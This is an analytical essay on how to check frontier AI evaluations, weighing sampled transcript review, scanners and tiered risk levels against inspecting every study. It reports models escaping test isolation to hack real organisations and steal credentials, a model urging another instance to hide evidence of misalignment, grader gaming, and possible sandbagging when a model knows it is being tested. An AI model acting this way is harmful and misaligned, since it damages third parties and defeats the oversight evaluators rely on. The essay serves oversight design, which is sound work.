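These figures hold only if the reviewer recognizes every fault. If she notices only half of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 falls from 96% to 79%. She also can't estimate the total precisely from the faults she finds. Three faults in 300 transcripts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or between 4 and 58 faulty transcripts in the whole evaluation.

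Twenty wrongly scored runs can change the overall success rate by at most 1 percentage point. But if all twenty are among the 200 runs on the ten hardest tasks, they can change the success rate on those tasks by 10 points. Reviewers should therefore read more transcripts from the tasks that matter most to the conclusion. If they also want to estimate the overall fault rate, they should weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

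According to Transluce, a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens. A transcript of 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 words, would take ten hours to read at 250 words a minute, and 300 of them would take 3,000 hours. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full and, for others, reading only the beginning and end or the messages around a moment of interest. This makes the work feasible, but the reviewer will miss some faults even in the transcripts she has sampled.

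Sampling is unsuitable for detecting isolation breaches. If the model escapes from the test environment once in 2,000 runs, a sample of 300 has a 15% chance of including that run, and a single escape may damage someone else's computers. The team needs an automatic check of every run, preferably one that blocks unauthorized connections and stops the run immediately. The check should use network logs that the model can't alter, because a transcript may not show everything the model did. METR reports that in the incidents OpenAI disclosed to it, the model sometimes tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

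The model's version also needs an automatic check in every run, because testing the wrong version could invalidate the whole evaluation and a program can compare identifiers with almost no effort.

### Automated transcript review

A program that searches transcripts for signs of trouble is called a scanner. Some scanners look for fixed words, and others ask a language model to judge the transcript. Dubois and colleagues built one after a model did unexpectedly badly on hacking tasks:

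1. They read some low-scoring transcripts and saw that the model had declined to take key steps, often because it called them too dangerous.
2. They searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but missed refusals in other words.
3. They defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and had a language model assign each transcript to one.
4. They compared its answers with a researcher's labels on a sample that covered different models and evaluations.

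They generally advise including unflagged transcripts in the sample, since otherwise nobody will learn what the scanner misses. People who label the sample should preferably not know the scanner's answers. A team that changes the language model behind the scanner has to validate the whole setup again. Scanners also make errors such as attempting the task instead of grading it or reporting something that isn't in the transcript.

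Meridian Labs and AISI developed *Inspect Scout*, a free tool for this work. It can search thousands of transcripts for faulty environments, refusals and signs that the model has detected that it is being tested. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built its own system to look for cheating, described in its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three language models review each transcript using a rubric and information about the intended solution. Each rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5.

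CAISI found that models had cheated in its past evaluations by obtaining the solution or gaming the grader. Its staff confirmed every successful case it reported. This protects against false alarms but doesn't show how many cases the reviewing models missed.

Few miss rates have been measured, and the clearest figures come from a much more ordinary use of AI, taking food and drink orders. *Catching One in Five* compared a language model's judgments of an ordering agent's conversations with a full review by people. The model found 2 of 9 recurring problems (22%) in one batch. In another, it flagged none of 100 rounds, although people confirmed 23 separate defects. A better model with a more specific rubric might do much better on hacking transcripts, but a developer shouldn't assume so without testing.

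The study also criticizes the usual practice of reporting how often a judge agrees with people. If 1% of transcripts are faulty, a scanner that flags nothing agrees with a perfect human reviewer 99% of the time. The developer should instead measure what proportion of the faults the scanner finds and how many sound transcripts it flags.

Suppose a scanner finds 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound transcripts. In the imaginary evaluation, it would flag 18 of the 20 faulty transcripts and 99 sound ones. People would read 117 transcripts to confirm 18 faults, while a random sample of 300 transcripts would contain three faulty ones on average. If the scanner found only 22% of faults, people would read about 103 transcripts to confirm four.

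Even the poor scanner finds slightly more faults with less reading, but it may miss some kinds of fault altogether. The team therefore also needs a random sample, which contains every kind roughly in proportion to how common it is.

Reading transcripts that the scanner passed is an inefficient way to measure its misses. With the better scanner, only two of the 1,883 unflagged transcripts are faulty, and a reviewer who reads 100 of them has about a 10% chance of finding at least one. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, instead inserts known failures into records of real coding sessions and measures how well automated reviewers rate them. If a team plants 50 faults and its scanner finds 45, the true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%. This estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, so the method can't measure how well the scanner finds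 faults that nobody has thought of.

### Three levels of checking

A developer could assign each evaluation to one of three levels, much as Brosteanu and colleagues assign trials to risk classes. The numbers are only examples for an evaluation with 2,000 transcripts.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use it | No decision about release or safeguards depends on the result | The result is one of several behind such a decision | The result could settle the decision, or the test has human participants |
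| Automatic checks of every run | Model version and network connections | Also a scanner for cheating, refusals and broken tools | Also a second scanner built on a different model |
| What people read | 60 random transcripts | 300 random transcripts and all flagged ones | Also every success, and 100 failures, on the ten hardest tasks |
| Elicitation | Confirm that the tools work | Rerun 50 failures with a larger budget | Also have someone outside the team try to improve the setup |
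| Tolerance limit | 3 faults in the 60 | 7 faults in the 300 random transcripts | The same 7, or a conclusion that changes with the rule for cheating |
| Trigger for more checking | The limit, or a plan to use the result in a safety decision | The limit, or a score within 5 points of the threshold | The limit, or a serious fault of a new kind |
| Response | Find the cause and move to level 2 | Find the cause and move to level 3 | Find the cause, repeat the affected tasks and postpone the conclusion |

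At every level, one unauthorized network connection stops the run and starts an investigation, and one run with the wrong model version prompts a check of all the others. If the true fault rate is 1%, the limits at levels 1 and 2 each raise an alarm in about 2% of evaluations. If it is 5%, they raise an alarm in 58% of evaluations at level 1 and over 99% at level 2. Level 1 is a weak check, acceptable only if nobody relies on the result for a safety decision.

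The imaginary evaluation would probably start at level 2, because the developer also has other evidence about the model's hacking ability. Its score of 36% is within 5 points of the threshold, so it would move to level 3. Someone with no stake in the release date should agree to the level beforehand, just as someone with no stake in a trial's outcome should agree to its risk class.

An evaluation team can fix a broken tool and run the task again, whereas a hospital in a clinical trial can't repeat a missed week-12 reading. The team should repeat all 20 runs of that task, including the successes, because repeating only the failures can only raise the score, and repeating only suspicious successes can only lower it.

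### When the evaluation is itself a trial

A human uplift study needs the protections of a trial as well as those of an AI evaluation, because it has human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the primary outcome.

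Much of the study would satisfy a GCP monitor. An ethics board approved the protocol and its amendments, and all participants gave written consent and completed safety training. An independent statistician randomized them. Couriers with no part in the assessment mixed the samples from both groups, so the assessors couldn't tell who had used AI. The team registered the study before participants began and wrote the analysis code before learning who was in which group.

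A risk-based plan would have concentrated on the following points:

- **The version of the treatment.** Participants received GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version. Adding new models is closer to real use, but the result then describes a changing mixture.
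- **AI use in the control group.** Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 controls (5.3%) reported occasional use, and excluding them changed no conclusion. Some participants may not have admitted it, so 4 is probably a minimum.
- **Changes to the definition of success.** After the study had ended, the team reduced the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original amount. It did so before learning who was in which group, so it could not have chosen the change to favour either one.
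- **Attendance.** Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions. When they counted as failures, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the controls succeeded at growing cells, which was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among those who attended regularly, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025).

The low completion rate was a more serious problem. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the controls and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, or about 45 people in all, but only nine did. With so few, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it provides little evidence that AI doesn't help.

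With a tolerance limit on the combined completion rate, the team could have had a warning without seeing either group's results. But it might have come too late to be useful, because the study had a fixed end date and the central tasks take weeks. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or a longer trial.

### How existing standards fit in

Several documents already cover parts of the scheme. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. It recommends defining the purpose of a test before running it, recording every change to the prompts and grading, and checking automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample. The guide covers automated question-and-answer tests but not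 agents or human uplift studies, so it would apply only partly to the imaginary evaluation and not at all to the biology trial.

OpenAI's text covers agents in more detail. It asks evaluators to review samples for cheating, refusals and similar problems in every assessment, and to report how confirmed cases affected the score. It cites METR's test of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, whose measured time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the successes. OpenAI doesn't set a sample size or a threshold for further investigation, which are the main things a risk-based plan would add.

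*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reports on tests for chemical and biological dangers. The checklist covers whether the report gives the exact model version, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the uncertainty, which results would have changed the conclusion, and how much time the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues state that it assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so a developer could meet every item and still have tested the model badly.

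The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is less specific about method. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the imaginary evaluation, the evaluators would have to show that the score reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test, that it predicts what the model could do against real computers, and that another team could obtain a similar score. Reading transcripts helps mainly with internal validity.

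*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of whole companies. These resemble GCP audits more than GCP monitoring, because the auditors would examine a company's security, governance and safety decisions as well as its tests. The auditors would need extensive records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists material that a company's own auditors should see, including unredacted reports and raw logs from adversarial testing and the minutes of board discussions about risk.

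Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence an audit provides. At level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Level 2 involves more access to non-public information, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. These levels differ from the three levels of checking above, because a reviewer could read every transcript that a developer supplied and still have to trust that the developer had supplied them all.

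The proposal also accounts for changes made after an evaluation. Drugs rarely change after a trial, but a developer can change a model, its tools or its safeguards within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and continuous automatic monitoring of the systems that change fastest. In the imaginary evaluation, the report could state that the 36% applies only to the tested version with the tested tools and budget, and that the team must decide which tasks to run again if any of these changes.

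## Whether risk-based checking suits frontier evaluations better than inspecting every study

A developer that used the three levels of checking would leave most transcripts unread and give many evaluations only a light review. A GLP laboratory would have someone independent look at every study. Anyone who prefers the risk-based approach for frontier evaluations has to accept five premises:

1. There are too many evaluations, and they move too fast, for an inspector to attend each one.
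2. People can name in advance the errors that could change a decision.
3. Those errors leave traces in records that a central reviewer can search.
4. Someone can correct a missed error before it does harm.
5. Someone independent can overrule the developer.

### Too many evaluations for the inspectors

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites a 2024 estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. The pace has probably increased since then. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

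Outside testers get only a small part of the time between releases. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some other evaluators have had more than 20 working days, while others have had no access before release.

The number of runs is also very large. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations, as described below. A person spending ten minutes on each run would need about 23,500 hours, or 13 working years, to read them all.

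But inspecting every study, as GLP requires, wouldn't mean reading every run. Suppose a release involves 40 evaluations and each takes an inspector two days. Sixteen inspectors could finish in a five-day week, and a large developer could afford them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation. If an inspector costs $500,000 a year, $1 billion would pay for 400 inspectors over the five years.

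People who can recognize a faulty evaluation are scarcer than funding, and they can't read everything. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models, three outside researchers investigated. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Inspectors who attended every evaluation would probably have to rely on AI agents that make similar errors.

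The first premise is therefore true of transcripts but not of evaluations. A developer can't have people read every transcript, but it could send someone to inspect every important evaluation if it hired enough inspectors.

### Naming the errors in advance

In July and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had attacked real systems during hacking evaluations. These incidents are a good test of the second premise, because almost any list of critical factors for such an evaluation would include isolation from the internet.

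Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag tests in an environment run by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access. In fact they had it, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Six runs led to break-ins at three organizations:

- In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. It eventually recognized that the system was real but did not stop for that reason.
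- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

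OpenAI's models were also tested in an Irregular environment with an unintended internet connection. According to OpenAI (2026), a model exploited a real website because the site's domain matched a fictional target's name. AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but didn't explain which uses were allowed. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model exposed a server holding attack code to the internet, though there is no evidence that anyone used it.

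| Tests | What went wrong | Who noticed | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | The test machines had an internet connection that neither company knew about | Anthropic, in a review it began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in | 12 to 16 weeks after the earliest incidents, in April |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | A similar misconfiguration | Irregular, which told OpenAI two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular to its own incidents | Unclear |
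| Several developers' models at AISI | Models had internet access without clear rules for using it | AISI's security monitoring, which detected unusual data transfers | Three days after the evaluation began |

In Anthropic's case, the victims did not report the activity, and the two organizations that Anthropic had made contact with by the time of its report had not detected it.

Either kind of check could have caught the fault at Irregular. An automatic check of the network log would have shown the first outside connection, if it covered Irregular's machines. An inspector could have found the fault before the first run by trying to open an outside web page from a test machine. But an inspector who only compared the prompt with the written plan would have seen "no internet access" in both and approved the test.

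Reading a random sample of transcripts would have been much less reliable. A reviewer who read 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had only a 6% chance of seeing any of the six harmful ones. If she had read 15%, the share that level 2 of the scheme above requires, the chance would have been 62%. She might also have noticed internet traffic in a harmless run, but she could hardly have relied on that.

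One objection is that these errors look obvious only in hindsight. Probably nobody had listed "a fictional company shares its name with a real one" as a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature.

However, a developer doesn't have to foresee every route to an error if one control blocks them all. Blocking outgoing connections would have prevented every incident at Irregular, regardless of the fictional company's name. AISI couldn't use that control because the models needed the internet, so it had to specify which uses were acceptable. Such a list is much more likely to have gaps.

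Naming an error also doesn't ensure that anyone checks for it. Anthropic considered isolation important enough to mention in its prompt, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular properly verified that isolation. Anthropic later said that measures that might have helped included checking all internet access before the tests and monitoring the logs live. Most of the second premise therefore still stands, but these incidents are poor evidence that developers will act on the risks they have named.

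### Whether the errors leave traces

Once Anthropic began its review on 23 July, its records were good enough for it to identify all three incidents by the next day. METR also searched its own evaluations for similar incidents. METR (2026) reported in a security update that an initial scan had found no evidence that any agent had hacked outsiders. This result is provisional, because METR promised a more detailed account.

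Hacking a real company leaves obvious traces, such as connections to unfamiliar addresses. Other errors are harder to find, because an evaluation usually has no comparable sites and a fault shared by all its runs won't stand out. Developers could partly solve this by comparing contractors. If they had pooled their network records, they might have seen outside connections at Irregular and none at other contractors running similar tests. But they would have to share information about unreleased models with competitors. They can check isolation without pooling records, because any unauthorized connection is a fault.

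A model that behaves differently under test is a more serious problem. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI showing that models may do so when they detect that someone is testing them. If a model deliberately fails a dangerous task, its transcript may look just like that of a model that can't do the task, and searching 2,000 such transcripts would not help tell the two apart.

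Sometimes the model's written reasoning reveals the problem. In Anthropic's second incident, reviewers could read how Mythos 5 first recognized that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. But this was a mistaken belief, not an attempt to deceive, and a model hiding its ability might not write down its reasons. Apollo Research plans to examine whether reasoning behind attempts to undermine OpenAI's safeguards would be detectable.

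An inspector in the room would see the same behaviour as the central reviewer, so this objection doesn't favour inspecting every study. Evaluators need a different test to find a hidden ability. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with access to a model's internal workings, and permission to train it further, can find dangerous abilities that they would miss by questioning it. Most outside evaluators don't get such access.

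### Whether there is time to correct a missed error

Evaluators who find a faulty grader before release can usually correct it and rerun the test. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can also restrict it after release. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't take back the copies others have made.

The correction may still come too late to be useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November 2026 and covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The 113-day gap is slightly longer than the 2024 estimate of 110 days between major releases, so a developer may already have a newer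 model by the time an outside reviewer questions its threshold decision.

Some errors do harm during the test itself, and rerunning the test can't undo it. The package that Mythos 5 published was public for only an hour, but that was enough for the model to take credentials from a security company. AISI contained its problem within about an hour of detecting it, but the evaluation had started three days earlier.

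Developers also use new models internally before releasing them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* warns that existing outside checks mostly don't cover the risks of this internal use. A rule against releasing a model before its checks are complete would therefore leave part of the risk uncovered. A similar rule is needed for giving a model access to the developer's systems.

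The fourth premise is reasonable for errors in scoring a model that the developer still controls, but it is false when a model escapes from a test or its weights are public.

### Whether anyone can overrule the developer

Outsiders already challenge developers' claims. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated AI research in the February edition of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized a staff survey in the report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, but it could only publish its disagreement.

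In September 2026 the two companies promised outsiders much closer access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators embedded in a developer should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access". Later that month both companies, with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

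The companies were less generous in negotiations, at least at first. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text of reports.

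On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal tools and systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the access is broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR had much worse terms for an earlier review of another section of the August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company made no redactions.

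OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

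Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

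Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another concern. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund its work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. METR takes no payment from developers, although they give it model access and computing credit.

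None of these announcements gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. An unfavourable report may embarrass a developer, and perhaps drive away customers or investors, but that isn't the same as a drug regulator refusing approval.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, fine a developer, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to approve each model before release, so the Commission might not act until people are already using a model.

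The fifth premise is therefore the weakest. Outside evaluators can see and publish more than they could a year ago, but only a government can overrule a developer, and so far few governments can do so.

### The case for inspecting every study

The clinical evidence for lighter monitoring does not cover the evaluations that matter most, because ADAMON and OPTIMON both left out high-risk trials. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is more like the excluded trials than like a low-risk trial, such as a comparison of two ways to close a wound.

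Risk-based checking also gives developers a reason to understate the risk of their evaluations if they rate it themselves, because the rating determines how closely each evaluation is checked. Drug companies have a similar incentive, but the regulators who allowed lighter monitoring can still refuse to approve their drugs, while most AI developers face no equivalent check.

A fixed rule is also easier to enforce. An outsider can check fairly quickly whether each evaluation has a signed inspection record. But to judge whether the developer was right to call an evaluation low-risk, the outsider has to understand the model, the test and the decision that depends on it. Being able to check compliance from a list is a real advantage when outsiders have little access and no power, even if the rule wastes some effort.

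But a GLP unit checks a study against its plan and raw data, not whether the plan was good. The survey that METR criticized would probably have passed such an inspection, because Anthropic could have reported every answer accurately and still drawn too strong a conclusion from too few people. Any of METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have passed too.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirming a developer's assessment from testing the model with independent methods. It defines confirmation to include checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which goes further than GLP inspection. But both a GLP inspector and someone confirming the developer's work could still miss that better prompts would double the model's score.

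Inspectors can also have too much to read. When six METR employees started work at Anthropic, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Requiring them to inspect every evaluation could make this worse, because routine tests would take up time they need for the dangerous ones.

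### Three evaluations under both schemes

Suppose a model answers 200 questions about laboratory work with viruses, and the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if it gets at least 60% right. The model gets 114 right, or 57%, so the decision would change if graders had marked six correct answers wrong. An inspector would verify the plan, watch some of the grading and confirm that the graders' records and the report both show 114 correct answers, but she might never check whether any answers marked wrong were actually right.

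The risk-based scheme puts the test in level 3. At ten minutes per answer, two biologists could each regrade all 200 answers in about 33 hours, which fits even a one-week testing window. Someone outside the team would also try to improve the prompts and tools. Charnock and colleagues likewise suggest the deepest access, including to the model's internals, when a release decision depends on the result.

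The risk-based check is better here, but only if the developer assigns the test to the right level. A developer that wanted to avoid stronger safeguards could call the test one of several pieces of evidence and choose level 2. A score of 57% would still move the test to level 3, because it is within 5 points of the threshold. But if weak prompts had held the score down to 50%, the developer might never bring in an outsider to improve them. The rules should therefore require the full check for tests of this kind, whatever their score.

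**A routine benchmark for a minor release.** A developer makes a small update to its model and reruns a coding benchmark to check that nothing has broken. No safety decision depends on the result. If the developer does this 50 times a year, spending a day inspecting each rerun would take 50 days. The risk-based scheme would check the model version automatically and have someone read 60 transcripts, mainly to find broken tools. Inspecting every rerun is hard to justify here. GLP itself would probably allow a process-based inspection, perhaps once a quarter, because the procedure hardly changes.

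Many minor releases can add up to a major one. If each update raises the score by 2 points, no single result looks important, but after five updates the model scores 10 points higher than the last fully evaluated version. The developer should therefore compare each new score with that version's score, not with the previous update's, and repeat the dangerous-capability tests when the difference passes a limit it set in advance.

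When an agent test might have network access, both schemes can fail if people apply them mechanically. An inspector who attends one run out of 2,000 will probably not see an escape, and a reviewer who samples transcripts afterwards may find it months late. The automatic check of every connection, which applies at all three levels, is therefore essential. Before the first run, someone independent should also try to reach the internet from the test machines. This takes minutes and would probably have exposed the fault at Irregular.

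If the test needs internet access, as AISI's did, the team should list the permitted sites and actions, give the model that list, and block everything else where possible. Someone should watch the alerts while the test runs, including on nights and weekends. AISI's evaluation began on a Saturday, and the institute identified the problem the following Tuesday. OpenAI has said it will review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, how it handles requests for internet access, and what it expects on monitoring and when to stop a test.

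| Evaluation | What inspection of every study adds | What risk-based checking adds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology threshold test | A check that the developer can't waive | Regrading and attempts to improve the setup | Both |
| Minor benchmark rerun | Very little | A cheap check for broken tools | Risk-based |
| Agent test with possible network access | A test of the isolation before the first run | Automatic monitoring of every run | Both |

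### A mixed scheme

A developer could combine the two by setting a minimum check that no risk score can remove. It would apply to every evaluation that informs a safety decision or could affect computers outside the test. Someone independent of the evaluation team would:

1. Confirm before the first run that the plan states the decision, the threshold and the rule for counting cheating.
2. Test the isolation directly, or the alarms and limits if the models have internet access.
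3. Compare the final report with the complete list of runs and with a sample of transcripts.

Suppose 15 of the 40 evaluations for a release qualify, and the minimum check takes one inspector a day and a half per evaluation. Five inspectors could finish these checks in four and a half working days, whereas inspecting all 40 evaluations at two inspector-days each would take them 16. The developer would then use the risk levels to decide how much regrading, rerunning and reading to do beyond this minimum.

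The developer could still avoid the minimum by claiming that an evaluation informs no safety decision. An outside reviewer should therefore check a random sample of the evaluations the developer has excluded. If a developer wrongly excludes 5 evaluations out of 100 exclusions in a year, a reviewer who examines 10 of the 100 has a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five in the sample. With 20, the chance is 68%. The sample could still miss all five, but the developer can't know in advance which exclusions the reviewer will check.

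The inspectors could belong to an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of to the managers responsible for the release, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes. Embedded evaluators could then check the audit team's work. Transluce already has a similar assignment at OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it will examine the company's own alignment evaluations for gaps and possible improvements.

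Evaluators also need to be checked. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe waiting periods when moving between auditing and the AI industry. Such a body would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient auditor, but it would take time to set up. The field is also so small that most qualified people have probably worked with at least one of the developers.

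A mixed scheme can also become a formality. An inspector with 15 evaluations to sign off in a week may tick "isolation tested" because the contractor assured her that the test machine was cut off from outside networks. The record should state what she did and what happened, for example that she tried to open three outside addresses from the test machine and all three attempts failed.

Developers could adopt the minimum voluntarily, but they could also drop it when a competitor is about to release a model. The EU is probably in the best position to make it binding. The EU already asks developers, in its Code of Practice, to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't specify what that means. The Commission could begin with evaluations that decide a safety threshold and those in which a model might reach the internet, because missed errors in these are the hardest to undo.
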